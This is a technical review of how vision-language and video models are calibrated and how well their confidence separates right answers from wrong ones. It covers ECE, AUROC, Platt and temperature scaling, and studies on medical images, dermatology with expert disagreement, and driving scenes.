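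ECE and AUROC both have practical problems. Byun and colleagues point out that most answers from very overconfident models fall in the top bins, leaving too few in the others to measure. They therefore prefer a variant, adaptive calibration error (ACE), whose bins all hold the same number of answers. AUROC depends on how the software treats ties in confidence, which are common because models often give the same few round numbers. The formula that Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) print in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* gives ties no credit, so a model that always gives 90% would score 0. Their results include a model with an AUROC of exactly 50.00% on three datasets, which suggests that their code counted ties as half.

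### Medical image questions

Byun and colleagues tested eight open models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on three sets of medical image questions, mostly about radiology. They used the agreement among a model's sampled answers as its confidence, and found every model overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, was right 65% of the time with an average confidence of 95%. Larger models were usually more accurate but not consistently better calibrated, and no prompting strategy reliably helped.

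Platt scaling, a simple correction, helped much more. It uses questions with known answers to fit a logistic curve that converts the raw confidence into the probability that an answer is right. Averaged over the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed-ended questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended ones. The remaining error measured by ACE was about 0.10 in both cases, so the correction was less complete than it appears from ECE alone. As in the worked example, AUROC didn't change. For example, InternVL3-8B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.522 on closed-ended questions both before and after the correction.

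To improve the ranking, Byun and colleagues added a hallucination score to the logistic curve as a second signal. The score is based on how answers vary when the image changes slightly, and it requires 20 extra samples per question. Adding it raised AUROC by 5.3 points on average and 7.3 points on open-ended questions, but made little difference on closed-ended questions.

Du and colleagues tried to improve confidence figures by interrogating the model. They warned it against confident mistakes, challenged its answer or asked it to explain, and had a separate language model set a new confidence. On 1,179 closed-ended medical questions, this lowered the ECE of a medical version of LLaVA from 0.44 to 0.26 and raised its AUROC from 0.49 to 0.55. Across the four models they tested, AUROC after interrogation was between 0.55 and 0.59, so the new figures were still poor at distinguishing mistakes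 from correct answers.

*MVC-Bench* (2026) compares corrections for medical image classification across more than 1,638 experiments. Its proposed method, which adds a penalty during training, had the lowest ECE in 10 of 12 settings on familiar data.

In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained models to state more accurate confidence figures. They took 4,000 questions from OmniMedVQA and made versions with a black image or different wrong options. They sampled ten answers to each version and used the share that were right as the target for the model's stated confidence. They then tested the models on new questions from OmniMedVQA and on two unfamiliar datasets. The table shows the results for MedGemma-4B before and after training.

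| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (familiar) | 71% → 81% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.219 → 0.111 | 0.628 → 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA (unfamiliar) | 46% → 46% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.445 → 0.243 | 0.533 → 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA (unfamiliar, hardest) | 24% → 23% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.617 → 0.257 | 0.486 → 0.514 |

On the familiar dataset, ECE rose after training, even though the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far better. Its average confidence was now 72% on right answers and 32% on wrong ones, compared with 83% and 76% before. Its confidence therefore averaged about 64% overall, but it was right 81% of the time, so most of the remaining calibration error is underconfidence, which Platt scaling could probably reduce.

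SteerConf, a competing method, asks for confidence at several levels of caution and combines the answers. Its ECE on the same dataset was much lower, at 0.050, but its AUROC was only 0.693 because its confidence clustered around the average accuracy on that dataset. On MedXpertQA, where accuracy was much lower, its confidence stayed high and its ECE rose to 0.487. A low ECE on one dataset can therefore occur because a model's usual level of confidence happens to match the difficulty of the questions.

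Senoglu and colleagues also worked out how many correct and wrong recommendations the model would give for 100 patients if it gave one only when its confidence was at least 6 out of 10. On OmniMedVQA, the trained MedGemma would give 71 correct recommendations and 3 wrong ones, and abstain on the rest. Qwen2-VL-7B would give 45 correct and 3 wrong. On MedXpertQA, training cut wrong recommendations from 76 to 25 for MedGemma and from 80 to 20 for Qwen2-VL.

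The fall on MedXpertQA overstates the improvement. AUROC there is close to chance, so the trained MedGemma abstains more often but doesn't choose the right cases to abstain on. If its choice is effectively random, the 25 wrong recommendations come with about 8 correct ones, down from about 24, and about three in four recommendations would still be wrong. A well-calibrated model that couldn't tell which of its answers were right would give a confidence of 2 out of 10 every time and recommend nothing.

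### Reading confidence from inside the model

In *Separating Capability from Confidence*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's stated confidence, such as "90%", is a poor measure because it depends on the prompt, the format and the rewards used in training. They trained two small models, Qwen3-VL-2B and MedGemma1.5-4B, on the medical dataset SLAKE, rewarding correct answers. Afterwards, the models stated nearly maximal confidence almost every time. On six unfamiliar datasets, the AUROC of Qwen3-VL-2B's stated confidence fell from 0.70 to 0.51, even though its accuracy rose.

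Their alternative, DualRead, leaves the trained model unchanged. It runs the question, image and finished answer through the model again and records the activations just before the answer begins and after it ends. Small classifiers use these activations to estimate how likely the model was to solve the question and how likely it is that the image supports the answer. DualRead then averages the two estimates on a log-odds scale.

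On SLAKE, DualRead had an AUROC of about 0.95 for both models. On the unfamiliar datasets, the average was only 0.67 for Qwen3-VL-2B and 0.65 for MedGemma. A simpler classifier that reads a single activation did slightly worse on SLAKE but better on the unfamiliar datasets, at about 0.69. Agreement among eight sampled answers was weaker on SLAKE, at 0.83 and 0.74, but held up better on VQA-RAD, one of the unfamiliar sets:

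| AUROC on VQA-RAD | Qwen3-VL-2B | MedGemma1.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| DualRead | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Agreement among 8 samples | 0.77 | 0.74 |

DualRead requires one answer and one extra pass, while sampling requires eight full answers. DualRead is clearly the better choice for a hospital whose cases resemble the training data. In other settings, its advantage over sampling is mostly speed.

Token probabilities can also carry information that stated confidence lacks. Dang and colleagues compared the two in seven models on six sets of general multiple-choice questions about images. On MMBench, a broad test of everyday image understanding, GPT-4o's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.91 and its stated confidence 0.70. But on the much harder MMMU-Pro, InternVL2.5-4B's token probabilities scored only 0.32 and its stated confidence 0.78. An AUROC of 0.32 means that the token probabilities tended to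 be higher when the model was wrong. Neither measure is reliably better, so evaluators should test both on the questions they care about.

### Is text the wrong format for confidence?

Tang and Chen (2026) take the argument against text further in *OmniMed-Jev*. A language model learns probabilities for the next token, but a doctor needs the probability that a diagnosis is right. Getting the second from the first takes an extra step that standard training never optimises. Tang and Chen therefore give the model a list of possible answers, such as diagnoses, "present" or "absent" for each finding, or a range of cell counts. An added component scores each answer, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training then rewards the model for putting probability on the correct answer.

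They compared this with a model that started from the same point and trained on the same images but learned to write its answers as text. Accuracy was similar except at counting cells, where the text model did better. The table shows each model's ECE.

| Task | Text output | Scored candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an organ or tissue | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Findings on chest X-rays | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Counting cells | 0.42 | 0.04 |
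| Estimating a measurement | 0.13 | 0.09 |

This doesn't establish that text was the cause, because Tang and Chen acknowledge that their model also received more supervision per image and had an extra trained component. They also reconstructed the text model's figures from the probability of each candidate's wording, rather than asking the model to state its confidence. For cell counts, the reconstruction never ranked the correct number first.

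The benefit was also mainly in calibration. On chest X-ray findings, resolution fell from 0.078 to 0.010. Fewer mistakes may partly explain the drop, because resolution can't exceed the uncertainty term, which shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Tang and Chen tested only on data from the same sources as the training images, so we don't know whether the calibration would hold at a different hospital. Platt scaling brought Byun and colleagues' models to an ECE of about 0.04 with text output, so good calibration doesn't require a new format. The stronger reason to score candidates is that it gives a probability for every option, including the ones the model didn't choose.

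### Driving questions

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, October 2026) tested five models with up to 10 billion parameters on four sets of driving questions, using clean images and versions with glare, fog, motion blur or a partly blocked lens. Two of the models, DriveFusionQA and Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, were built for driving. Alpamayo can also plan a path, but the study tested only its answers to questions.

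For AUROC, they used a score called VAUQ, from Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*. It starts with entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over the answer. It then hides the parts of the image that received the most attention and measures how much the entropy rises. With $H$ for entropy, $v$ for the image, $t$ for the question and $y$ for the answer,

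$$s = H(y \mid v, t) - \alpha\,\bigl[H(y \mid v_{\text{masked}}, t) - H(y \mid v, t)\bigr].$$

A higher score means more doubt. Suppose two answers both have an entropy of 0.2, and $\alpha$ is 2, as in the driving study. If hiding the key regions of the image raises the first answer's entropy to 1.0, its score is 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −1.4. If the second answer's entropy rises only to 0.25, its score is 0.2 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. VAUQ treats the second answer as less reliable because the model was almost as sure without the key regions. The method needs attention weights, so it doesn't work with closed models.

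Park and colleagues had good results with it on general image questions. On a dataset where some pictures contradict common knowledge, it gave LLaVA-1.5-7B an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence. It did much worse on driving. The table shows results on clean images for DrivingVQA, which is based on the French driving theory test, and NuScenes-QA-mini, which asks about objects around the car.

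| Model | DrivingVQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NuScenes-QA-mini: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 0.215 | 0.536 | 42% | 0.495 | 0.670 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 55% | 0.195 | 0.551 | 38% | 0.547 | 0.635 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 54% | 0.219 | 0.513 | 45% | 0.295 | 0.647 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 50% | 0.135 | 0.490 | 35% | 0.238 | 0.616 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 46% | 0.240 | 0.566 | 50% | 0.191 | 0.517 |

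DriveFusionQA had the lowest ECE on DrivingVQA but an AUROC no better than chance. Mammen and colleagues conclude that its confidence is reasonable on average but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The second part may be true, but the AUROC doesn't test it, because it was calculated from VAUQ scores, while the ECE and Brier scores use the model's own confidence. The AUROC shows that VAUQ failed to separate this model's right answers from its wrong ones, and the model's own confidence could do better or worse than VAUQ.

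The Brier scores don't have this problem, but they are poor. On both datasets, every model scored between 0.265 and 0.601 in every condition, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored with a constant confidence of 50%.

The models' confidence changed little when glare degraded the images in NuScenes-QA-mini. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 42% to 30%, while its ECE rose from 0.495 to 0.634. If the model was overconfident throughout, these figures imply an average confidence of about 92% on clean images and 93% with glare. The same calculation for Gemma4-E4B gives about 93% in both cases. On DrivingVQA, corrupting the images changed accuracy by only a few points, perhaps because models can answer many of the questions from knowledge of traffic rules.

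The other two datasets are less informative. On STRIDE-QA, which asks for distances and directions, models answered only 9–18% of clean questions correctly, and ECE ranged from 0.31 to 0.62. Open Spatial Reasoning has just 50 questions, too few for a stable ECE estimate. Mammen and colleagues also tried a method that emphasises the relevant parts of the image. It raised Alpamayo's accuracy on clean DrivingVQA images by 7.4 points but worsened its ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

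### Choosing a score

Suppose a clinic has time to check 20 of every 100 answers. It needs to find the 20 most doubtful, so only the order of the confidence figures matters. AUROC is a good first measure, and the error rate among the 80 unchecked answers is a more direct one. A model that gives 99% confidence when right and 91% when wrong would work well for this clinic despite its poor calibration.

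A clinic that acts on the probability itself needs calibration. If a mistake costs $C$ and a review costs $R$, the clinic should review a case when the expected cost of a mistake, $(1 - p)C$, is higher than $R$, which happens when the probability $p$ of a right answer is below $1 - R/C$. With mistakes five times as costly as reviews, the threshold is 80%. If the model always gives 90%, the clinic would pass every case, at an average cost of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 reviews per case. With the figure relabelled to 70%, the clinic would review every case, at a cost of 1 review per case. Calibration prevents the more costly policy, but the clinic still has to check everything because the model gives safe and unsafe cases the same figure.

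Relabelling can repair calibration but not ranking, so it makes sense to choose a confidence method by its AUROC on cases like those it will be used on, and then calibrate it on local cases with known answers. The Brier score on a separate set of local cases can show whether the calibrated confidence is better than always reporting the model's average accuracy. The calibration needs repeating if the model, the prompt or the mix of patients changes.

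A single confidence figure, even one that scores well, can leave out the probability a decision depends on. If a model gives hemangioma a 70% probability, the case for a biopsy depends on whether the remaining 30% is mostly for melanoma or mostly for skin tag.

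## Testing doubt where experts disagree or the outcome is open

To check a model's calibration, an evaluator needs to know which diagnoses are right, and she doesn't know this for the growth that divided six dermatologists. Such cases are common. In *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye (2024) reports that panels of three dermatologists were unanimous on 35% of cases with patient-taken photographs and disagreed completely on another 35%.

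When experts disagree on a diagnosis, evaluators usually take a vote and treat the majority diagnosis as correct. Suppose 60% of dermatologists favour one diagnosis and 40% favour another on each of 100 lesions. A model that always names the majority diagnosis with 95% confidence matches the majority label every time, so it looks slightly underconfident. But a dermatologist picked at random would agree with it on only about 60 of the lesions, and by that measure it is 35 points overconfident. The table compares it with a model that names the same diagnoses with 60% confidence.

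| Reference | Answers right | ECE at 95% / 60% confidence | Brier score at 95% / 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 100% | 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.003 / 0.16 |
| Randomly chosen dermatologist | 60% | 0.35 / 0 | 0.36 / 0.24 |

An evaluator who relied on majority labels would prefer the 95% model, and correcting its confidence to match those labels would raise it to 100%.

Scoring against a randomly chosen expert fixes this but still gives only an average. If experts were unanimous on half the lesions and split 60 to 40 on the rest, a model that always reported 80% would be perfectly calibrated, yet 20 points off on every lesion. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) therefore proposes comparing the model's probabilities with the full distribution of human judgements for each case.

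That requires a reference for how much doubt each case deserves. The evaluator can use the spread of expert opinion, or the frequency of each outcome after similar beginnings. (An agent with an incomplete instruction needs a different test, because it can ask the user.)

### Expert opinion as the reference

To measure how much experts disagree, testers ask several of them to diagnose the same photograph independently, with the same information as the model. The share who choose a diagnosis then serves as its probability.

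This share does predict what other experts will say. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* compared the majority labels of five radiologists on chest X-rays with the answers of three other radiologists. When the five were unanimous, the three matched the majority 95% of the time on average. When the five split three to two, the three matched the majority 63% of the time, close to the 60% that the split implies. The paper also recommends reporting results separately for each level of agreement. Asking another doctor to settle the split doesn't remove the doubt, since a different doctor might have decided the other way.

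Small panels give only a rough estimate of how expert opinion divides. If experts split 60 to 40 between two diagnoses, a panel of three will be unanimous 28% of the time, and 35% of the time its majority will back the less popular diagnosis. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), two randomly chosen dermatologists agreed on the main diagnosis in 58% of cases, and two panels of three agreed in 71%.

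A bigger problem is that experts also disagree because some of them are wrong. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) asked six dermatologists, each with over 20 years' experience, to diagnose 190 magnified skin images that all of the study's neural networks had misclassified and 80 that all had classified correctly. Biopsies had confirmed most of the labels that the researchers could trace. The dermatologists correctly diagnosed 29.6% of the misclassified images and 66.2% of the others. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.275 on the misclassified images and 0.456 on the others.

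Cino and colleagues conclude that the difficult images are intrinsically ambiguous, and attribute part of the difficulty to blur and other defects. The drop in agreement supports this, but the drop in accuracy is harder to interpret because of how they chose the images. Suppose 80% of lesions with a certain appearance are moles and 20% are melanomas. Good networks will answer "mole", so the images they all get wrong will be the melanomas. A dermatologist who also answers "mole" will be wrong every time, despite judging the appearance sensibly. Separating ambiguity from error would require biopsy results for all lesions with that appearance, including those the networks got right.

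Unclear labels can also produce disagreement. In *CheXthought* (2026), which includes 22,712 chest X-rays read by at least two people, agreement was poor on the label "Pleural Other" (kappa 0.23). This label covers several conditions of the lining of the lung, which readers tended to name individually. A poorly defined label shouldn't make a model less confident about what an X-ray shows.

How much disagreement counts as error depends partly on the evaluator's assumptions. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed the same annotations under two assumptions. When the analysis assumed that every item had one correct label shared by all annotators, ambiguous items were about nine times more likely than clear ones to be mislabelled. When it assumed that each annotator had their own correct label, ambiguous items had fewer errors than clear ones.

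Asking experts how confident they are can't replace measuring how much their answers differ. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026, *In the Eye of the Beholder*) asked the same five people whether a sentence followed from a caption and later whether it followed from the corresponding photograph. On photographs where all five agreed, their average confidence was 5.4 out of 6. Where they split three to two, it was still 4.8, so many of them disagreed confidently. Seeing the photograph rather than the caption didn't clearly reduce disagreement. Riedler and colleagues also tested 13 vision-language models on these items and found that the models' uncertainty, computed from token probabilities, only weakly tracked people's.

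### Calibrating to a distribution of labels

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show how to correct a model's confidence when experts disagree. They start from temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities $p_k$. A $T$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a $T$ below 1 raises it. The evaluator normally chooses the $T$ that gives the majority labels the highest probability.

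In an artificial example, Tao and colleagues made three groups of cases, one of which had labels split 70 to 30. Temperature scaling on majority labels gave $T = 0.62$, which raised the model's confidence. Its ECE against the majority labels fell from 3.3% to 1.1%, but its ECE against labels drawn from the true split rose from 6.3% to 9.6%.

They prove that if the model's confidence on the ambiguous cases already exceeds the share of experts who agree with it, this bias always makes the chosen $T$ lower than the one that would best match the experts. Every majority label in such a group is the same, so more confidence always improves the fit to those labels. They also prove that the error on a case grows with expert disagreement if the model's confidence doesn't fall as disagreement rises and more disagreement means a smaller majority.

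The remedy is to fit $T$ to the experts' distribution. With $\pi_k$ for the share of experts who choose label $k$, the quantity to minimise for each case is

$$-\sum_k \pi_k \log p_k = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\bigl[-\log p_a\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the average penalty when the label $a$ comes from a randomly chosen expert. With many cases, one random expert's label per case is therefore enough, because the sampling noise averages out. A hospital that assigned its doctors to cases at random wouldn't need a panel for this correction.

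Tao and colleagues tested several versions on image and text classifiers. The table gives the ECE in percent for one classifier per dataset, measured against labels drawn from the annotators' distribution. The "flexible correction" adjusts the scores for every pair of labels. The version in the last column uses majority labels and estimates disagreement from the model's average doubt.

| Dataset | Temperature from majority labels | Temperature from one random label per case | Flexible correction from full distribution | Temperature without annotators' distribution |
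|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (small photographs) | 4.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| ChaosNLI (pairs of sentences) | 10.6 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| ISIC 2019 (skin images) | 18.7 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| DermaMNIST (skin images) | 22.3 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 5.1 |

When they fitted the flexible correction to majority labels instead, it did worse than plain temperature scaling in seven of eight settings. The choice of reference mattered far more than the formula. The version in the last column is less dependable, because a model's average doubt need not match the experts' disagreement. With another classifier on ISIC 2019, this version lowered the ECE only from 17.0% to 15.5%.

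The skin results are weaker evidence than the others because the dermatologists' opinions were simulated. Tao and colleagues generated nine opinions per ISIC image from a table of how often doctors confuse one condition with another. A textbook melanoma and a borderline one therefore got the same expected disagreement. The results show that the method can correct average confidence, but not that it can identify ambiguous photographs. They also come from classifiers that output probabilities. Platt scaling of a model's stated confidence, with a random expert's label as the target, should work similarly, but Tao and colleagues didn't test this.

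The same mistake affects systems that return a list of possible diagnoses instead of one. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) found that lists calibrated on majority labels left out critical skin conditions too often. Calibrating on labels sampled from the experts' distribution fixed this.

### Do models doubt the cases that dermatologists find hard?

Correcting a model's average confidence does little to help a clinic if the model is equally confident about every photograph. Dolphin and Knowles examined this problem in their September 2026 study of commercial models. Their photographs come from SCIN, a public collection of 5,033 cases from people who responded to web-search advertisements and photographed their own skin. Up to three dermatologists reviewed each case, from a pool of ten who were US board-certified and had an average of 14.8 years' experience. The dermatologists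 and the three models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) rated their confidence on the same one-to-five scale.

To compare the models with doctors, Dolphin and Knowles left out one dermatologist at a time and checked how well that dermatologist and each model agreed with the other two. They could do this for only 78 cases, because the public data don't record which dermatologist gave which diagnosis and they had to reconstruct those links. These cases were harder than average. The table also includes the main confidence result, from 318 cases. All figures are for photographs alone.

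| | Shares a diagnosis with either peer | First diagnosis matches peers' consensus | Correlation of top confidence with dermatologists' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-out dermatologist | 74% | 29% | not applicable |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 68% | 29% | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% | 22% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 17% | 0.05 |

Gemini matched the consensus about as well as a dermatologist did, although dermatologists did not match it well. Adding the patient's age, symptoms and other details improved Claude's scores on all four of the study's agreement measures and worsened Gemini's.

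All three models were overconfident. Among diagnoses given a confidence of five out of five, 67% of Gemini's and 47% of GPT-4o-mini's appeared on at least one dermatologist's list. This standard is lenient because a diagnosis counted even if the other two dermatologists had rejected it. Higher confidence went with more agreement when Dolphin and Knowles pooled first, second and third diagnoses, but much of that may reflect models giving lower confidence to their second and third choices.

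A referral rule would use the confidence in the first diagnosis, which hardly varied. It averaged 4.1 to 4.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5. A model would produce roughly these figures by answering "four" almost every time and "five" in most of the rest. A clinic would therefore refer almost nobody if it referred patients with a confidence score below four, and most patients if it referred those below five. Neither threshold would pick out the difficult cases, because confidence barely tracked which cases the dermatologists found hard.

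Dolphin and Knowles measured difficulty by the dermatologists' average confidence in their first diagnoses, not by how much they disagreed. Riedler and colleagues' results suggest that low confidence and disagreement don't always go together, so Dolphin and Knowles's study doesn't show whether the models' doubt matched the spread of opinion. An average over three people is also noisy, which would lower the correlation even for a model with excellent judgement. But this noise can't explain why the models' own ratings varied so little.

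Of the 716 available cases, the study used the 318 whose photographs all three dermatologists considered good enough to grade. It therefore left out many of the photographs that should have produced the most doubt. It also left out the companies' strongest models because of their cost, and those models may behave differently. A follow-up could include the poor photographs, ask each model for the probability of every plausible diagnosis, and compare those probabilities directly with the dermatologists' answers.

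### Outcomes as the reference

Expert opinion is less useful when the question is what will happen next. The right probability that a car ahead will brake is how often cars brake in similar situations, whatever observers believe. The evaluator has to decide which situations count as similar and find enough of them, with outcomes recorded without bias. Medical records are often biased. For example, doctors mostly biopsy lesions that worry them, so cancer is more common among biopsied lesions than among all lesions that look alike.

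One way around these problems is to test models on scenes with known odds. In *PAWBench*, Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) gave 11 video generators pictures of coins, spinners and similar devices, and had each generate 50 continuations per scene. They compared the outcomes with the true odds using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For a fair coin, a model that produced 70% heads would score 20 points, and a perfect match would score zero. Across the 25 scenes with known odds, the models averaged between 20.5 and 43.1 points, excluding scenes with too few readable outcomes. Even a perfect model would average about 6 points on a coin because of chance, so chance doesn't explain most of the error.

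*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in six models to concentrate on a few outcomes. In Veo 3.1's videos, for example, the die landed on the same number every time the result was readable. With 32 videos per scene, the statistical test could detect only large errors, so a model that passed might still have the wrong odds.

The true probabilities of what will happen next on a road are unknown, and each recording shows only one outcome. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts without estimating the distribution of outcomes for any particular scene. It uses 200 recordings from Argoverse 2, a dataset of drives in US cities. Eleven video models received up to two seconds of each recording and generated 16 versions of the next six seconds. Software then measured quantities such as the distance to the car ahead after four seconds,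 in both the generated videos and the real one.

If a model's futures follow the real odds, the real distance is just like a seventeenth sample. When all 17 distances are in order, the real one is equally likely to be in any position:

$$\Pr(\text{real outcome has rank } r) = \frac{1}{17}, \qquad r = 0, \dots, 16.$$

It should therefore be the smallest or the largest in 2/17, or 11.8%, of cases. This holds for both quiet streets and busy junctions, so Liu and colleagues could pool scenes with very different odds. They first passed the real video through the model's own compression and reconstruction network so that differences in image quality would not affect the measurements. They also fixed their main hypotheses and analysis before measuring any of the test videos.

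The real outcome fell outside all 16 generated ones in 28–61% of cases, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues also calculated a spread ratio, the average distance between two generated outcomes divided by the average distance from a generated outcome to the real one. This ratio should be 1 but ranged from 0.36 to 0.79. The table shows five of the models. Its last column gives the reduction in forecast error compared with ignoring the scene and drawing outcomes from other drives of the same type.

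| Model | Real outcome outside all 16 | Spread ratio | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct forecast | 11.8% | 1 | highest possible |
| Orbis 2 | 28.0% | 0.76 | 56% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 29.5% | 0.70 | 45% |
| Epona | 49.5% | 0.57 | 26% |
| Vista | 51.2% | 0.49 | −17% |
| DriveLaW-Video | 61.2% | 0.42 | 12% |

If outcomes followed a bell curve and Orbis 2 had the centre right, its ratio of 0.76 would mean that its outcomes were about 64% as spread out as real ones. In one scene, chosen to illustrate the failure, the car ahead braked in reality but in none of Orbis 2's 16 futures, so a planner that estimated risk from those futures would have put the chance of braking at zero.

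Too little spread is only one cause of the misses. Orbis 2 and Cosmos3-Nano missed on both sides, which suggests that their forecasts were roughly centred but too narrow. Epona tended to place the car ahead too far away, and several models got the speed of their own car wrong almost from the start. Vista receives only the last frame, which gives little indication of speed, so its forecasts should have been wider.

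The error reduction matters because a forecast that ignores the scene can pass the rank test, much as a model that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel when an evaluator pools scenes. A model can therefore pass with the wrong odds, but failing does show that its odds are wrong, provided the measurements are sound. As a check, Liu and colleagues replaced the real video with one of the generated ones, and the excess of misses disappeared.

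These models generate video and don't state any confidence in words, so the results don't show whether a vision-language model would account for the chance that the car ahead brakes. An evaluator could test this by asking the vision-language model many times to predict the distance to that car after four seconds, then checking where the real distance ranks among its answers. The same test wouldn't work on the paths planned by a vision-language-action model, because those paths are choices about how to drive rather than forecasts. If a pedestrian might step off the kerb, 16 nearly identical slow paths could be right even though the pedestrian's next move is uncertain.

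## Checking whether stated confidence responds to the image and the reasoning

A model can learn to be calibrated without examining the individual case. Suppose it is right on 90% of easy-looking geometry questions and 50% of hard-looking ones, and reports the figure for each type as its confidence. Its calibration error will be close to zero, and its AUROC will be above chance because it makes most of its mistakes on the hard-looking questions. But it will still report 90% when it misreads an angle in an easy-looking diagram.

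To test whether a model's stated confidence responds to the image and the reasoning, an evaluator changes one of them in a way that should affect the confidence and checks whether it does. She can damage the image, replace part of the reasoning text, or hide that text while the model states its confidence. She can also check whether the stated confidence drops after the model writes "wait" or "let me recheck".

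### Damaging the image

In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) asked two models with about 2 billion parameters to identify the dish in each of 100 food photographs from four options. He then repeated the questions with the photographs degraded in six ways typical of phone pictures (compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and low resolution), each at three strengths. For every answer, he tried to record both the model's stated confidence and its internal confidence, measured as the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

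Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

| Condition | Accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Moderate low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
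| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The other model, SmolVLM, produced a readable confidence figure in only one of 15 trial attempts. Its internal confidence had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.96.

Both columns describe the same answers to the same photographs. Except in severe low light, Qwen2-VL-2B's token probabilities contained useful information about its mistakes, but its written confidence did not. This gap suggests that the failure lies in how the model reports its confidence, which better vision alone wouldn't fix. The evidence is thin because the model made few mistakes. It made only one on the clean photographs, so the top row reflects its confidence in a single wrong answer, and the next three rows rest on 7 to 13 mistakes each. The prompt also contained a sample reply with "Confidence: 85", which may have encouraged similar figures.

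A larger model from the same family had the same problem. In *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), Ferdous compared the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL, both compressed to 4-bit precision. From the smaller model to the larger, the average AUROC of internal confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.98, but that of stated confidence rose only from 0.61 to 0.69. The uncompressed small model was the best example of calibration without discrimination, because its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.011 but an AUROC of only 0.56.

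The follow-up also casts doubt on the collapse in severe low light. The uncompressed small model got 60% right in that condition, compared with 22% a day earlier under the same settings. The follow-up accepted replies without the requested "Answer:" label, such as "beignets", and the first study may have marked some of these wrong.

### Damage that leaves nothing to see

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested the extreme case more carefully. They added simulated fog to up to 1,000 outdoor scenes and asked five small models to identify an object inside a red box, again from four options. They measured the fog by visibility, the distance at which a black object almost disappears. Accuracy stayed high down to a visibility of about 60 metres and fell to chance by about 4 metres.

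At 2 metres, four of the models were guessing, yet their average internal confidence was between 0.68 and 0.84 and their average stated confidence between 0.61 and 1.00. The fifth model had low internal confidence throughout and gave no readable figures for stated confidence. AUROC can't reveal this overconfidence, because when every answer is a guess, no confidence figure can separate the lucky guesses from the others, and even an ideal model would score about 0.5. Average confidence, however, should fall to about 0.25.

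Fauzan and Surya told two of the models to give a low number if the image was too unclear, but the models' stated confidence at 2 metres still averaged 0.96 and 0.90. When the list of answers included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the four confident models chose it for 85–97% of the questions at 8 metres. They could apparently detect the fog, but neither kind of confidence reflected it.

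An evaluator should keep increasing the damage to the images until accuracy reaches chance. Fauzan and Surya calculated that the five levels of a widely used fog test correspond to visibilities of roughly 110 to 55 metres, where their models still answered almost as well as on clean images. An evaluator who stopped there would see steady confidence and steady accuracy and find nothing wrong.

Internal confidence can also become less reliable when a model reasons before it answers. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) measured how well confidence ranks answers, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On mathematical questions about images, asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason first lowered the score of its token probabilities from 0.43 to 0.22. Once the reasoning contains "so the answer is 3 inches", the model assigns a high probability to "3 inches" as its final answer, whether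 or not it is right.

To test this explanation, Welch and colleagues hid every mention of the final answer in the reasoning text and recalculated the probabilities. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 it had without any reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Reasoning didn't lower the score for agreement among ten sampled answers in this way, and on the mathematical questions it raised that score from 0.35 to 0.68.

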